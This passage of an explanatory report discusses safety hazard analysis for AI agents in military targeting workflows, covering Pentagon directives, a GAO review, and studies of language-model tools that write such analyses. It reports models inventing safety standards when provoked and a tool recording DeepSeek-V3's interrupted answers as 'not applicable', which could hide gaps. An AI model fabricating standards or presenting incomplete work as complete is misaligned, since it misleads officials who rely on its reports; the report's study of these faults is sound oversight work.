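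An agent that writes options for a commander does not meet that definition. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing targets to an operator, so it could cover an agent built into a weapon's fire-control system. It would not normally cover the headquarters workflow, even though that workflow could lead a commander to attack the wrong building.

That may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a new review every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated text seems to be public. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note, warned that the order could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. An official should check the directive again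 before signing.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the headquarters moved from approving attacks to monitoring them, the analysts would have to redraw the control structure, because the commander's main command would then be to halt an attack.

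The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI cover decision tools more directly, but they are in a memo rather than a binding instruction. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review of ten AI projects, including tools for tactical decisions. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the tenets. On three projects, officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, which the tenets encourage. Some of the projects were at an early stage.

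As of February, the Pentagon office that helps staff learn about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, so a headquarters may have to look elsewhere for an independent reviewer.

### Analyses written by language models

Language models can do much of the tedious work. In July 2026, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* presented a tool in which a model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates a blank for each combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill in the blank or explain why that combination does not apply. For the headquarters, this would guarantee 32 entries. Other software rejects vague words such as "adequate", flags claims that an analysis is complete, and stops the tool from emailing a report with errors unless an engineer records a reason.

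This can save days of typing and cross-referencing. The tool can also compare two versions of an analysis, which would help when the workflow changes and analysts have to redo part of the analysis. All the study's experiments cost only tens of dollars in total.

The researchers then had the tool analyse itself. They derived 29 rules for such tools from the hazards, 21 about the analysis a tool writes and eight about matters such as keeping logs and recording model versions. Analyses by a pair of strong models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, reflected 18 of the 21 and all eight of the others. Analyses by a weaker pair reflected 12 and three. When the researchers gave the strong pair a description of a different tool, which reviewed code, the pair's analysis again reflected all eight, including precautions against hidden instructions that the description had not mentioned.

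The 21 rules also improved the tool's behaviour on 20 requests designed to provoke faults, such as inventing a safety standard. Its average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. This is a good argument for giving such tools specific rules, although the researchers chose the scoring criteria themselves.

In one study, the number of findings depended heavily on the model. Five models were given the same instructions to analyse a car's emergency brakes, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The longer list may contain repetition and the shorter one may have serious omissions, but the study can't show whether either is true because no safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison.

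Its automatic coverage score has a similar weakness. A pair of models mentioned three of the eight governance rules when given a 227-word description of the tool, and all eight when given a 490-word description with the same components. The researchers treat raw coverage as partly a measure of length, and report that an earlier, stronger result did not hold up when repeated. They conclude that the tool can help expert reviewers but can't replace them.

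Filling in every blank in the table also doesn't guarantee that each entry was thought through. When DeepSeek-V3 gave eight incomplete answers, the tool recorded them as "not applicable", with a log entry. An official who read only the finished table could mistake an interrupted answer for a decision that there was no danger.

Independent review should start before anyone opens the tool's output. The reviewer can write a few loss scenarios from staff interviews, then check whether the tool found them. If possible, the tool should run on a different model from the workflow's agents, so they are less likely to make the same mistake.

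MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon guidance in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. The same rules would work well for hazard analyses. The guidance also bars developers from entering non-public information into AI services outside the department's approved systems, so a headquarters could not simply send its control structure to a commercial model.

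### Tracing a requirement back to a loss

An official can learn a lot by choosing one requirement at random and asking the analysts to justify it. For example, the official might ask why software must refuse to release a draft if the clearance covers different coordinates than the draft does.

| Link | What the analysis should contain |
|---|---|
| Test | Testers changed a coordinate at each stage of a run, and the software refused every draft that no longer matched its clearance. |
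| Requirement | Software must refuse to release a draft if the coordinates in a clearance differ from those in the draft. |
| Loss scenario | The identification agent moves the launcher from the yard to the warehouse after the site-status agent has cleared the yard. The orchestrator sees that every task is complete. |
| Unsafe control action | The orchestrator releases a draft when a clearance in it covers a different location from the one in the draft. |
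| Safety constraint | The workflow must not present a protected or friendly site as open to attack. |
| Hazard | The workflow presents a protected or friendly site as open to attack. |
| Loss | An attack kills or injures civilians. |

The links hold, but the official should also ask what happens if the correction arrives after the release. The recall rule suspends a package when a *site's* status changes, for example because a clinic opens, but not when a *target's* location changes. The package would still show the launcher in the yard, so the analysts need another requirement to cover this case.

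Tracing backwards reveals requirements with no purpose and weak links between steps. It can't reveal a hazard that has no requirements at all, so the official should also start from each hazard and work forwards. A short acceptance checklist could include these questions:

- Does every hazard lead to at least one requirement, with a test result and a named owner?
- Do the people who do the work agree that the drawing shows what they do?
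- Does each unsafe control action state a context in which the command is dangerous?
- Does every "not applicable" have a reason that a person has checked?
- Which losses, threats and parts of the system did the analysts exclude, and who agreed?
- Has someone outside the team analysed at least one important command independently?
- Who will monitor the assumptions, and what change would stop the workflow?
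- Which findings remain open, and who has accepted the risk in writing?

An analysis done for show can still have a complete table and a neat diagram. One sign of such an analysis is that it changed nothing. If the analysts finished after the last design decision and every finding ended with "existing procedures are sufficient", they probably had no power to change the workflow. Another sign is that most remedies are instructions for the reviewer to be more careful, without more time or better information to do so.

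The official can also ask an analyst to explain a scenario without notes, or ask the reviewer when the team last watched a shift. Pereira and colleagues' worked example depended on interviews with developers because the documents did not make clear what counted as an active track. If nobody at the headquarters remembers talking to the team, the team probably based its analysis on the manual.
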